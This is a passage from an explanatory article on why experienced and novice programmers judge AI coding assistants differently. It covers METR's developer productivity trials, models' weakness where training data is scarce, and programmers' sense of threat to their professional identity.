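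This gap is evidence against the idea that both groups report accurately. If veterans disliked assistants because the tools slowed them down, the veterans in the trial should have noticed that they were losing time. Instead, they believed they had saved time, and 69% of them kept using Cursor after the study. Many would have counted as satisfied users in a survey. The trial supports the view that experts in familiar code had little to gain from the tools of early 2025, but it doesn't show that veterans who complain have correctly perceived a slowdown.

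### Possible causes of the slowdown

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes. They found evidence that five contributed, evidence against six, and mixed, unclear or no evidence for the other nine. Two of the five likely causes, familiarity and tacit knowledge, are part of the explanation above. The other three are the size and complexity of the repositories, the low reliability of the AI output, and the developers' excessive optimism about it.

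The researchers had asked developers to rate their familiarity with each task in advance, on a five-point scale from "never done this type of task before" to "expert". AI slowed developers down more on tasks they rated 4 or 5, and also on tasks they expected to complete without looking anything up. The researchers collected these ratings only for the second half of the tasks, and they call the evidence moderate. Still, all the developers were experienced, so the comparison largely separates familiarity from years of programming.

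The developers' comments fit the ratings. One was working for the first time with Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves a change to the shared history. This developer thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI. Another learned from Cursor about a testing function that was already in the project. By contrast, a developer who maintained a very specialised part of the code said that an agent could not possibly do better there. The same experienced developer can therefore benefit from AI on one task and be worse off with it on another.

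On tacit knowledge, one developer said the AI behaved like a new contributor and put edits in the wrong place. Another described a line that had to stay because of an unusual backward-compatibility case. The developers knew what data the code would handle, but the model lacked this information, and it was hard to convey in a prompt. This evidence consists of comments, and the researchers did not compare tasks that needed more unwritten knowledge with tasks that needed less.

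Over-optimism helps explain why developers kept using the tools. They could work without AI on any task, so a developer who judged perfectly when to use it would have lost almost no time. But in the recordings the researchers labelled, developers used AI on about 84% of the tasks where they were allowed to. Some said they used it more than was productive because they were in an experiment. Others may have accepted slower work in return for less effort, although their comments on effort were mixed.

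The trial provides less evidence about difficult tasks, because the tasks were mostly short, well defined and in very familiar code. METR asked developers to break large tasks into pieces of two hours or less where possible, and one developer described the result as the usual kind of work "sampled from the small end". The slowdown therefore does not show that assistants do worse on the redesigns and investigations that senior programmers take on. The researchers also had too little data to compare many subgroups reliably, and they describe their evidence on causes as speculative.

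### A maintainer's account of jsdom

One participant, Domenic Denicola, published an account of what took up the time. Denicola is the only active maintainer of jsdom, which imitates much of a web browser in JavaScript and has just over a million lines of code. Between 15 March and 20 April 2025, Denicola spent 31 hours on 19 tasks for the trial, nine with AI and ten without.

Denicola was most surprised by how badly Cursor's agent matched the project's style. Its tests left out the link to the bug report, repeated the test's name in two places, and covered invented situations instead of reproducing the bug a user had reported. Denicola had to keep checking the results and refining the prompt. Eventually the agent could write three or four acceptable tests in a row before it went wrong again and Denicola had to restart it with the same prompt.

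The agent could have read many examples of these conventions in neighbouring folders, so they were not strictly tacit knowledge. Some of the veteran's advantage therefore came from early-2025 tools failing to use written information. Better tools could remove that part of the advantage without any new documentation, but they could not recover the reason for Marta's two-second pause if it existed only in her memory.

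The agent also did poorly at turning official web specifications into code. Denicola suspected that older versions of the specifications in the training data influenced the result too much. In one case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro kept adding a numeric constant that the current specification did not contain, even after Denicola objected. A web standards expert would spot the error at once but still have to spend time correcting it.

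Denicola found some repetitive tasks more engaging with AI, because getting the agent to do all the work became a kind of game, but doubted that AI made them faster. One test-writing task took 4 hours 20 minutes instead of the expected hour. Denicola warned against relying on such cases as evidence. Forecasts were too high for some tasks and too low for others, both with and without AI. Denicola's account helps explain how an agent can waste time, but the estimate of how much has to come from the whole trial.

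### Objections to the first trial

The sample was small, and the developers volunteered, but 12 of the 16 were slower with AI, so one or two unusual people don't explain the result. If AI had made no difference to anyone, 12 or more would have been slower by chance only about 4% of the time. The researchers also found the slowdown in several checks. For example, on tasks with usable recordings, it was 25% when they measured time from the recordings and 24% when they used the developers' own reports. The sample can't give a precise estimate for experienced programmers in general, most of whom do not maintain famous open-source projects.

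A second objection is that the participants had too little practice with the tools. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, noted that their exposure varied. Of the 16, 93% had used language models before, but only 44% had used Cursor. METR gave each a short training session and found a similar slowdown among those with and without earlier Cursor experience. The result also changed little when the researchers left out up to the first eight tasks each person did with AI. Denicola, who had little experience with agents because Google barred most outside AI tools at work, also doubted that lack of practice was a major cause.

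Much longer practice could still help. The one participant with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience worked faster with AI, but one person isn't enough to establish a trend. The researchers also point out that heavy use might make someone slower without AI as well as faster with it. Denicola thought that writing permanent instructions for the agent might be worth the effort for someone who used it every day, but not for nine tasks spread over a few weekends.

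The trial may also have missed a way of working that became more common afterwards. Denicola suggested writing detailed descriptions of all nine tasks, running an agent on each at the same time, and reviewing finished work while the others continued. An agent that got stuck for half an hour would cause little delay. In METR's analysis of its own staff, the person with the greatest time savings ran at least 2.3 main agents at once on average, while the others ran between 1.05 and 1.52. People who run several agents may differ in other ways, but METR concluded that its trial, which tested tasks one at a time, might understate what the tools could do.

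The result's age is the strongest reason for caution about applying it today. Developers completed most of the tasks in February and March 2025, using mostly leading models of the time. Becker and colleagues said that later systems might speed up the same people in the same repositories. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues were describing the pace of improvement as rapid and the capabilities as increasingly hard to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The 19% figure therefore applies to an early generation of agents, and METR tried to update it within months.

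### The late-2025 follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many developers were already using coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why the trial did not produce the update they wanted. Ten developers returned from the first trial and 47 new ones joined, with a median of 10 years' experience. Together they worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. The basic method was the same, but METR now paid $50 an hour.

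| Trial and participants | Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning developers were estimated to take 19% longer with AI at first and 18% less time later, but both late-2025 intervals include zero, so neither estimate rules out that AI made no difference. When some posts presented the −18% as proof of an 18% productivity boost, Bowley (2026) pointed out in *METR's developer productivity research* that METR had not claimed this.

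METR calls the data unreliable mainly because of two selection effects. More developers than before refused to take part if they had to do half their tasks without AI. One participant in the first trial felt torn when METR asked again, because they wanted to help but also liked using AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

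In an invented example, a developer has nine tasks that take 2 hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. Across all ten, AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer withholds the 20-hour task for fear of having to do it without AI, the trial covers only the other nine and finds no saving. Random assignment cannot correct this, because it happens after the developer has chosen which tasks to submit.

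METR thinks these effects probably made the measured savings too small, and that developers in early 2026 were gaining more from AI than they had a year earlier. It considers its data very weak evidence of how much more. The lower pay may have made people less willing to work without AI. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others found it hard to report their time because they worked on something else while an agent ran.

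In both trials, developers listed their tasks without knowing which ones they could use AI on. METR suggests that the lists may therefore fall between the work developers would have chosen without AI and the work they would have chosen with it. The results may not exactly describe either situation.

The difference between the two late-2025 groups does not clearly support the idea that familiarity is what matters. The new developers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller, newer and less mature ones, where an assistant should help more. Yet their estimated saving was 4%, against 18% for the returning developers. The intervals overlap so much that the true order could be reversed, and the returning developers had practice from the first trial and had agreed to come back.

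METR has since tried other designs, including a pilot in which everyone worked on the same task with one of two models (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, November 2026). People using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours. The pilot did not test work without AI, but a gap that large between two models suggests that an estimate from 2025 can quickly go out of date.

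### Predicting which tasks will benefit

Withholding tasks skews the trial's results if developers can tell which tasks AI will help with, because the trial then loses the tasks with the largest savings. If developers can't tell, they withhold tasks roughly at random with respect to the real benefit, and the remaining tasks are still representative.

In the first trial, developers greatly overestimated the average benefit of AI but were better at ranking tasks by how much it would help. AI did not slow them down on the third of tasks with the largest forecast savings, which were all at least 33%. The smaller the forecast saving, the greater the slowdown. Their forecasts of how long tasks would take also had correlations of about 0.6 with the actual times under both conditions.

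*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an independent reanalysis, looked for the same pattern in the second trial. AI reduced the time tasks took by an estimated 6% across the whole sample. The estimated reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour, compared with 5% on the others. In separate estimates for each developer, the largest saving was 25%.

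The difference between 12% and 5% is in the expected direction, but it is weak evidence. TFD chose the one-hour threshold after some experimentation, partly because higher thresholds produced bigger differences, and gave no confidence intervals. Choosing a threshold this way tends to exaggerate a pattern and can even produce one from random variation. Saving an hour is also more likely on a long task, so the comparison partly reflects task length. Agreement with the first trial makes the pattern more believable.

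TFD then estimated what the saving might have been without selection. The calculation assumes that half the tasks and developers were missing, gives the missing tasks an extra benefit equal to the gap between the two groups of tasks, and uses the developer with the largest saving to represent the missing developers. The result is a saving of about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large effect and did not offer the figure as a best guess. The data do not limit how much AI would help with tasks that nobody submitted, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

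Being able to rank tasks by how much AI will help is useful in everyday work only if the programmer also knows where in the ranking to stop using AI. Suppose a veteran ranks ten tasks correctly, and AI saves time on only the first three. If the veteran's forecasts are all too optimistic by the same amount, AI may seem worthwhile for the first eight, and five of those will take longer than they would have without it. A more sceptical veteran might use AI only on the first task and miss the savings on the next two. The two veterans could have the same job and skills and still give opposite accounts of the tool.

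### The missing novices

Neither trial included novices, so neither measured a gap between novices and veterans. The first required developers to have at least a year of professional experience and six months as an active maintainer of the repository, and most had far more. The tools slowed these developers by 19%, but novices might gain a great deal from the same tools, gain nothing, or lose even more time. Settling that question requires trials that compare juniors with seniors.

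The trials support part of the explanation. Ratings of individual tasks in the first trial suggest that familiarity reduces the benefit even among experienced developers. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) also reports that a review of 39 studies concluded that effects on productivity depend strongly on the type of task, the developer's experience and familiarity with the codebase. But this does not show that familiarity accounts for most of the difference between novices and veterans, since some veterans, like Marta after her move, barely know the code they work on.

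Unfamiliarity with the code can also make an assistant less useful to a novice. Someone new to jsdom might have saved hours by asking an agent where the tests were and how to run them, but might also have accepted the constant that Gemini invented, finished early, and recorded the task as a success until a reviewer looked at it.

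## Too little training data for specialised work

The quality of a model's code depends on the examples it was trained on. Few public examples exist for rare and old languages, embedded systems (the software inside devices such as pumps and car brakes), companies' private libraries, and recently changed interfaces. Researchers call this problem training-data scarcity. If experienced programmers do more of this specialised work than novices, they will see an assistant's worst results more often.

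A lack of training data can explain the disagreement only if models do worse where public code is scarce and experienced programmers spend more of their time on such code than novices do. Many benchmarks show that models do worse in these areas, although the strongest agents have closed much of the gap. Hardly anyone has measured whether experienced programmers do more of this work.

### How a model invents a function

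A library is a collection of ready-made functions that other programs can call. Suppose the payments company where Tom and Marta work has a private library called `ledger`, whose refund function is `ledger.reverse_entry`. Tom asks an assistant to write refund code. The model's training data did not include `ledger`, but it did include thousands of public payment programs, where such functions have names like `refund` or `create_refund`. After producing `ledger.`, the model might give a 40% probability to a name like `create_refund` and less than 0.1% to `reverse_entry`. The software picks `create_refund`, and the model then fills in plausible arguments for a function that does not exist. Nothing checks the name against the library's contents.

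If Tom pastes in the library's documentation, the context contains the name `reverse_entry` beside a sentence about returning money to customers. Programmers often reuse names that appear earlier in a file, so training has made models likely to do the same. The probability of the correct name might now be 95%, even though the model's weights have not changed.

These probabilities are invented, but *To See is Not to Master* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the effect in three small models, using two recent libraries, ndonnx and numba-cuda, as stand-ins for private ones. Without documentation, 26% of the models' calls to ndonnx were to functions it does not have. With a description of every function a task required, that fell to under 2%. For numba-cuda, it fell from 8% to just over 2%.

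Correct names did not guarantee working programs. Even when given the descriptions, the models used only about half of the functions each task required. One task required ndonnx's `multiply`, whose description specified that at least one input had to be in the library's own array format. The model called `multiply` on unconverted data, and the program failed. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, solved 27% of the ndonnx tasks without documentation and 38% with it.

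The programmer or the assistant also has to find the right page. Many assistants use retrieval, in which software searches the documentation and adds the closest matches to the context. The three retrieval methods that Zhang and colleagues tested found between 4% and 23% of the functions a task required, and irrelevant pages sometimes made the results worse. Further training on practice examples the model had generated worked better, raising one model's success rate on ndonnx from 23% to 48%. However, few programmers can retrain their assistant.

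### Scores in rare languages

The most direct way to test the effect of scarce training data is to give models the same tasks in languages with different amounts of public code. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, tested four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, in nine languages. On average, the models solved 79% of the tasks in Python and Java, which each have more than 18 million public repositories on GitHub. They solved 62% in R, Lua, Haskell, Julia and Racket, which each have between 22,000 and 981,000 repositories. In Gleam and MoonBit, two new languages with 2,900 and 400 repositories, they solved 9% of all tasks and about 1% or less of the hardest ones.

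How well a model handles a language depends on more than the amount of public code. Lua has about half as many repositories as R, yet the models did better in Lua in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that Lua benefits from its resemblance to Python. Models can therefore do well in a rare language if it is similar enough to a common one.

In Gleam and MoonBit, most of the failures were grammar errors, which suggests that the models could often work out what to do but not how to write it. In *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in Cangjie, a language released in 2024 for apps on the HarmonyOS operating system. They translated 248 Python tasks into Cangjie and gave them to six models. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 4.8% unaided. In 84% of the models' unaided failures, the code used grammar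 from another language, such as an `if` condition without the parentheses that Cangjie requires.

A summary of Cangjie's grammar only about 2,100 tokens long was enough to raise GPT-5's score to 50.4%. With retrieval from the full documentation, the score was only 26.2%, perhaps because a page about one function does not explain the grammar of the whole language. With the summary, the most common failures became calls to missing functions or calls with the wrong arguments, since the summary did not cover the contents of Cangjie's libraries.

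### Agents that run the code

An agent can recover from an invented name because it runs the code. If Tom's agent calls `ledger.create_refund`, the program stops and reports that no such function exists, and the agent can then search the library for the real one. GPT-5 solved 66.9% of the Cangjie tasks as an agent that could read the documentation and run the compiler, and 77% when it also had a Python solution to translate.

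Agents built on weaker models gained much less. The three that ran on Kimi-K2 or Qwen3-Coder solved between 19% and 32% of the tasks from a written description, fewer than the same models solved with just the grammar summary. Agents also typically use 10 to 120 times as many tokens as a single request with the summary. For every model they compared, Cheng and colleagues found that ten separate attempts with the summary were more likely to include a correct program than one agent run. A programmer benefits from the extra attempts only if tests can show which of the ten is correct.

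The most extreme results come from esoteric languages, which are designed to be strange. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands, which move along a strip of memory and change the numbers stored there. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested models on 80 short problems in five such languages. The best models solved all 80 in Python, but no model solved more than 11.2% in any of the esoteric languages, even with the documentation and several rounds of error messages. OpenAI's Codex agent solved 13.8% in Brainfuck in an early test, according to the EsoLang-Bench website.

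By June 2026 the best agents could solve nearly all of the problems. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) let six agents run their code in an interpreter as often as they wanted, in four of the five languages. GPT-5.4 solved an average of 99.7% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%.

| Language and model | Help available | Problems solved |
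|---|---|---|
| Cangjie, GPT-5 | None | 4.8% |
| Cangjie, GPT-5 | Retrieved documentation | 26.2% |
| Cangjie, GPT-5 | Grammar summary | 50.4% |
| Cangjie, GPT-5 | Agent with documentation and compiler | 66.9% |
| Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 | Documentation | 2.5% |
| Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 | Documentation and up to five rounds of feedback | 6.2% |
| Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 | Agent that had to write Brainfuck directly | 36% |
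| Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 | Agent free to choose its method | 98.8% |

The agents did so well in Brainfuck because they usually wrote Python programs to generate the code instead of writing it by hand. In one case, Opus 4.6 wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator whose 24,500-character output passed every test. The generator could name memory cells and reuse working pieces, so the agent did not have to keep track of every position itself. With generators banned, GPT-5.4 solved only 29 of the 80 problems. Plentiful training data in one language can therefore make up for scarce data in another if the agent can translate between them automatically.

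The six agents' scores ranged from 11% to 99.7% in the esoteric languages, but only from 73% to 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a test that uses real bug reports from popular Python projects. A web developer might hardly notice a difference between the agents, while a specialist in a rare language would find some nearly useless and others excellent. Written advice on the successful strategy made little difference to the weaker agents. Ready-made Python code for building generators raised the number of Brainfuck problems solved by Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 12 to 64, but by Claude Haiku 4.5 only from 4 to 7.

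These tests may exaggerate both how much scarce training data originally held models back and how far they have recovered. Esoteric languages are difficult as well as rare, so the low early scores partly reflect that difficulty. The problems are also short and come with an interpreter that gives immediate feedback, which much specialised work lacks. Code for a hospital pump can compile and still open a valve a tenth of a second late, and an agent with no access to the pump would get no error message. Cangjie, a new but otherwise ordinary language, is probably a better guide to what a specialist would have experienced with the models of 2025.

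*The Future of Software Engineering with AI* (Orosz, 2026) describes one such specialist, an embedded engineer whom Orosz met at a conference in February 2026. The engineer worked in C and Assembly, a language very close to the processor's own instructions, and still wrote more than half of the code by hand. Nobody else Orosz spoke to there had yet to move to coding mainly with agents. Even so, agents had been producing between a third and a half of the engineer's code since the release of Claude Opus 4.5, and the share was rising. One engineer's account proves little about embedded work in general, but it fits the benchmarks, which suggest that agents are still weaker at specialised work but are improving.

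### Libraries that have changed

Scarcity also affects popular languages when a library changes, because a new version starts with no public code, while code for the old one has accumulated for years. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, asked 11 models to use 270 functions that the makers of Python libraries had added, changed or replaced after the models' training data ended. Given only a short description of the change, the models often ignored it, and 43% of the programs that attempted to follow it ran. With the full documentation, 66% of such programs ran. Counting ignored changes as failures lowers these shares to about 34% and 58%. Functions that kept their name but took different arguments caused the most trouble, perhaps because the old way of calling them was so common in the training data.

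Those models learned from data no newer than 2023, but newer models still have the weakness. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) compared models' accuracy on functions that stayed the same and functions that changed across 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, three widely used Python libraries. GPT-5.5 scored 92.3% on the stable functions and 86.1% on the changed ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3% and 82.4%. When a model had to supply a missing call, giving it a description of the function improved its accuracy by 10 to 20 points, but telling it which version of the library the project used did not help.

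The errors were also harder to spot than calls to nonexistent functions. When these models chose the wrong function, it was often a real one from the same library, so the code might run and do the wrong thing. Cipollone and colleagues argue that agents have the same weakness, because an agent looks something up only when there is a sign that it needs to, and a call that runs gives none. That is plausible, but they tested models without tools, so it is unclear how often an agent's tests would catch the mistake. A gap of six or seven points is also far smaller than the gap between Python and MoonBit, and could hardly make an assistant useless, though it could annoy a programmer every day.

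### Who does the specialised work

There is very little evidence that veterans work more than novices on the kinds of code that are scarce in training data. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* includes a survey of 57 developers at one technology company in May 2025. About 24 of them had more than 20 years of experience and about 15 had less than five. Most used assistants for Python, Java or JavaScript, while others used them for languages such as C, Rust and COBOL, which dates from 1959 and still runs many banking systems. The survey charts experience and languages separately, so it does not show whether the COBOL programmers were the veterans. Even if it did, the comparison would probably rest on a few people.

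Some kinds of code that are rare in training data seem likely to go to experienced programmers. Few universities teach COBOL, and the people who know it best have often maintained the same systems for decades. Companies may also prefer to give code that controls a brake or a pump to someone with long experience. Other kinds of rare code have no obvious link with experience. A new hire has to use the company's private libraries from the first week, and a student may be quicker to try a new language such as Gleam than someone who has used Java for 20 years.

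When a library has changed, the lack of training data could affect novices more than veterans. In tests by Cipollone and colleagues, models did worst on functions from the newest versions and nearly as well on older ones as on functions that had never changed. Novices will run into this problem more often if they start new projects with the latest release while veterans maintain large, long-lived ones, which often stay on old versions because upgrading takes a lot of work.

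A language that one programmer rarely uses may also still be common in public code. In *How I use LLMs to program* (2024), Skarupke, an experienced programmer, reports using the tools about once a week, while interns and new hires had them open almost all the time. Skarupke found them most helpful with SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and with web programming. Public examples of both are plentiful, but Skarupke seldom wrote either. Skarupke used the tools little because most of the job was maintenance, for which the tools of 2024 were little help. This fits the explanation based on harder work in familiar code better than the one based on scarce training data.

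### A split by field or by experience

Scarce training data affects an assistant's suggestions in the same way whoever is writing the code. A first-year programmer who writes Assembly gets the same poor suggestions as a colleague with 30 years of experience, and may be worse off because they are less able to recognise an invented function. Both would get equally good suggestions if they were building ordinary websites. Scarcity alone is therefore a reason to expect embedded engineers to disagree with web developers, but not to expect novices to disagree with veterans.

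It could still produce a difference by experience if the two are correlated. Suppose an assistant saves everyone 30% of their time on common code and 5% on scarce code, and that veterans spend 40% of their time on scarce code while novices spend 20%. Veterans would save 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20% of their time, and novices 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%. In general, the gap between the groups is

gap = (*p*ᵥ − *p*ₙ) × (*g*꜀ − *g*ₛ)

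where *p*ᵥ and *p*ₙ are the shares of time that veterans and novices spend on scarce code, and *g*꜀ and *g*ₛ are the savings on common and scarce code. Here that is 20% of 25 points, or 5 points. The invented veterans do twice as much specialised work as the novices, yet the two groups end up with fairly similar savings. If the assistant made scarce work 20% slower instead, veterans would save 10% and novices 20%. Only a very uneven division of work, or a tool that does serious damage on scarce code, would lead one group to call it indispensable and the other to call it useless.

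Under the same formula, better agents should shrink the gap towards zero as their saving on scarce code approaches their saving on common code, however unevenly the work is divided. Programmers who cannot use the best agents would be an exception. Zhang and colleagues chose small models partly because companies with sensitive code may be unable to send it to an outside service. Marta's former employer, which made hospital equipment, had specialised code and banned outside AI services, so she would have been left with a weaker model. Veterans at such firms could keep reporting poor results long after agents had improved elsewhere.

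Researchers would need to know each programmer's years of experience and the share of their time spent on code that is scarce in training data to test whether the two are correlated. Stack Overflow's annual survey asks about both languages and experience, so individual responses could provide a first estimate for languages. That estimate would miss private libraries, but a company could fill the gap from its own code history by counting how often each programmer's changes call functions that exist only inside the company.

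If the same data also recorded how much time each person saved, they would show whether scarcity accounts for the difference. In the example above, both veterans and novices save 30% if they write only common code and 5% if they write only scarce code. If real veterans saved less than novices who used the same language and libraries, scarcity could not be the reason.

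## Threat to professional identity and attachment to the craft

A third explanation attributes the disagreement to the programmers rather than to the work or the model. On this view, veterans rate coding assistants low partly because the tools devalue a skill their standing depends on, and the discomfort makes them judge the tools unfairly. Programmers' essays on the subject often mix this with a separate claim, that some people enjoy writing code while others mainly want a working program. Evidence could refute the claim about bias, but productivity figures cannot show that either preference is wrong.

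### What counts as a threat to identity

*Under Threat* (Petriglieri, 2011) defines identity threat as an experience that a person interprets as a sign of "potential harm to the value, meanings, or enactment of an identity". Suppose Marta's colleagues used to admire how fast she wrote control software, and stopped when an agent became faster. That harms the value of her identity as a programmer. If "programmer" comes to mean someone who checks a machine's output, the meaning of the identity has changed. And if reviewing leaves her little time to write code, she has fewer chances to enact that identity.

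Under this definition, a threat depends on how a person interprets it, so the same agent can threaten Marta but not a colleague with the same job and years of experience. Researchers therefore have to ask people about threat rather than infer it from seniority. *When “Who I Am” Is Under Threat* provides questionnaires for all three kinds of harm, tested on groups as different as teachers and pregnant women in leadership. Information-systems researchers have built a similar scale for threats from technology to predict who will resist a new system, using students and faculty at an American university. The studies of programmers described below used interviews or their own questions, so their results are hard to compare with this older work.

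Petriglieri's theory sorts responses to identity threats into two groups. Some protect the existing identity by disparaging the source of the threat, hiding the identity, or stressing its merits. Others change the identity by making it less important, giving it a new meaning, or abandoning it. A veteran who calls agents a toy for people who can't code is disparaging the source. One who decides that the job was always about solving problems is changing the identity's meaning, and may become a keen user. Under this theory, threatened veterans could be among both the harshest critics and the strongest enthusiasts.

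*Exploring the social identity threat response framework* collected accounts of threat from 224 people and analysed 84 in depth. It found initial support for Petriglieri's framework, along with three responses the framework lacked: taking constructive action, ignoring the threat, and seeking help. *Under threat* (2021), an article by other researchers, argues that threats to occupational identity provoke negative emotion but also lead people to seek feedback on their work. An experienced programmer who feels threatened by coding agents might well be the first in the team to take a course on them.

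### From threat to a low rating

A threat to professional identity could lower a veteran's opinion of an assistant in stages. The veteran would first treat a call to a function that doesn't exist as typical of the tool, and correct code as a sign that the task was easy. The veteran would then use the tool less and so never get good at it.

A veteran programmer whose bias leads them to give up on an assistant early may still be right that it wasted their time. Suppose an assistant makes tasks take 10% longer while a programmer is learning to use it, and 20% less time afterwards. If the learning period covers tasks that would normally take 30 hours, they take 33 instead. The next 15 hours' worth of tasks take 12, which makes up for the three lost hours. A veteran who stops after the first 10 hours' worth has lost an hour and never reached the point where the assistant saves time.

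Programmers who avoid AI tools may continue to expect a larger change to their work than users report. Nine respondents to the survey for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, which ran from June to September 2026, had never programmed with AI. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how well 26 statements, such as "I find and fix bugs in code", described their programming with and without AI. Users and non-users both gave programming without AI an average of 3.76. For programming with AI, users averaged 3.27, while non-users, who were rating what they expected, averaged 2.50. Non-users expected their score for finding and fixing bugs to drop by 1.78 points with AI, while users reported a drop of 0.10.

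The large drop that non-users predicted looks like pessimism that experience with AI has not corrected, but it could also reflect optimism about AI. The statements asked what the programmer does, so someone who expected an agent to fix all the bugs would also have predicted a large drop. Five of the nine non-users had programmed for less than five years, so the group was not mainly veterans. Some may also avoid AI because it would actually help them less.

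### Older experiments on advice from algorithms

Psychologists studied people's reluctance to rely on algorithms well before coding assistants existed. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose whether a bonus would depend on forecasts by a statistical model or by a human. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake. If programmers react the same way, an assistant that invents a function loses more of their trust than a colleague who makes a similar mistake.

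Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found a different pattern. Their participants made an estimate, received advice, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight people give to advice can be measured by how far they move toward it. Someone who first estimates 100, is advised 140 and settles on 110 has moved 10 of the 40 points, a weight of 0.25. Lay people gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a person. National security professionals, who made forecasts regularly, relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

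The experiment's comparison of lay people with professionals does not show that veteran programmers are more sceptical than novices because they feel threatened by machines. It did not measure threat, and the professionals also gave little weight to advice from people, which confidence in their own judgement would explain. The advice was also a bare number, whereas a programmer can run a suggested function and see whether it works.

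Whether discounting advice is a mistake also depends on how good the advice is. The professionals in the forecasting experiment would have done better if they had given the advice more weight. But experienced developers in METR's early-2025 trial probably relied on AI too much, since it slowed them down even though they believed it had saved them time.

### Interviews with engineers

The most detailed evidence on programmers' identity comes from Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026), in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*. They interviewed 21 people at a large Danish software company a year after it began promoting AI tools, including coding agents, and counted how many people in each role described each kind of psychological cost.

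| Role | People interviewed | Disrupted craft identity | Loss of meaning and satisfaction | Distress about uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineers | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Software architects | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Testers | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Senior managers | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Every engineer described a disruption of identity. One said that "being a software engineer who writes code is sort of who I was". Another had been proud of navigating a codebase quickly with keyboard shortcuts, which no longer mattered much. None of the five senior managers described anything similar. Alami and colleagues suggest that the disruption depends on how much AI takes over the work in which people use their expertise. A veteran who still writes code all day would then feel more threatened than one who now plans systems or runs a department, even if both have programmed for 25 years.

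The groups are too small for a statistical comparison, and the count gives a passing remark the same weight as a complaint that fills half an interview. The company also rated staff on a five-level scale of "AI maturity" and pressed them to move up it. Some of the distress was therefore about being rated, and might be milder in a company that did not rate and press its staff this way.

Alami and colleagues found little opposition to AI at this company, which suggests that feeling threatened by it doesn't usually lead people to reject it. Those who used it sparingly did so mainly because of compliance rules, a lack of suitable tasks, and the demands of their normal work. The architect who complained of having become a "prompt monkey" was also delighted to have "a developer in my back pocket" for building prototypes. One engineer starts each day by coding by hand to maintain the skill, then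 uses AI for the rest of the work.

The clearest cases of avoidance had more to do with job security than with attachment to the craft. A test manager declined to try more advanced AI integrations because "a tester is easier to fire than an architect" and a mistake would have worse consequences for her. Another employee refused to connect AI directly to other systems because they feared being fired. Both avoided a tool because of a threat, as the theory predicts, but they could do so without believing that the tool was bad.

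Other interviewees adapted by changing what their job meant to them. One distinguished "delivering software" from "delivering code" and took pride in delivering software. GitHub's *The new identity of a developer* describes the same change more positively. In it, the developers who have gone furthest with AI call themselves "creative director of code" rather than producers of it. The change worked out for these developers, and GitHub has an incentive to publicise them because it sells Copilot.

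In *Out of Place in My Own Work*, Russo (2026) interviewed another 21 software engineers from several organisations and found a similar mixture. Russo describes six ways AI unsettles engineers, including changes in professional identity, broken concentration, and a loss of meaning in the work. Russo also accepts that AI makes software engineers faster, so an engineer can feel displaced by a tool and still benefit from it.

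Neither set of interviews shows how its participants saw themselves before AI. *Role and Identity Work of Software Engineering Professionals* (2026), a research plan, proposes to build a baseline from earlier studies of how developers and testers understood their profession. Without a baseline, it is hard to tell a loss caused by AI from the disenchantment some people would have felt after 20 years in any job.

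### Survey evidence by experience

Among the 48 AI users in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, the 14 with less than five years of experience rated programming with AI an average of 0.10 points lower than programming without it. The 34 with more experience rated it 0.64 points lower. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between the groups is 0.14 to 0.94, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The eight people with more than 15 years of experience had the largest difference, at 0.92 points.

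Slightly more than half of the gap arose because the experienced group rated programming without AI higher, and the rest because it rated programming with AI lower. This could reflect an attachment to the older way of working or, more simply, that people who have programmed for longer do it better and get more out of it.

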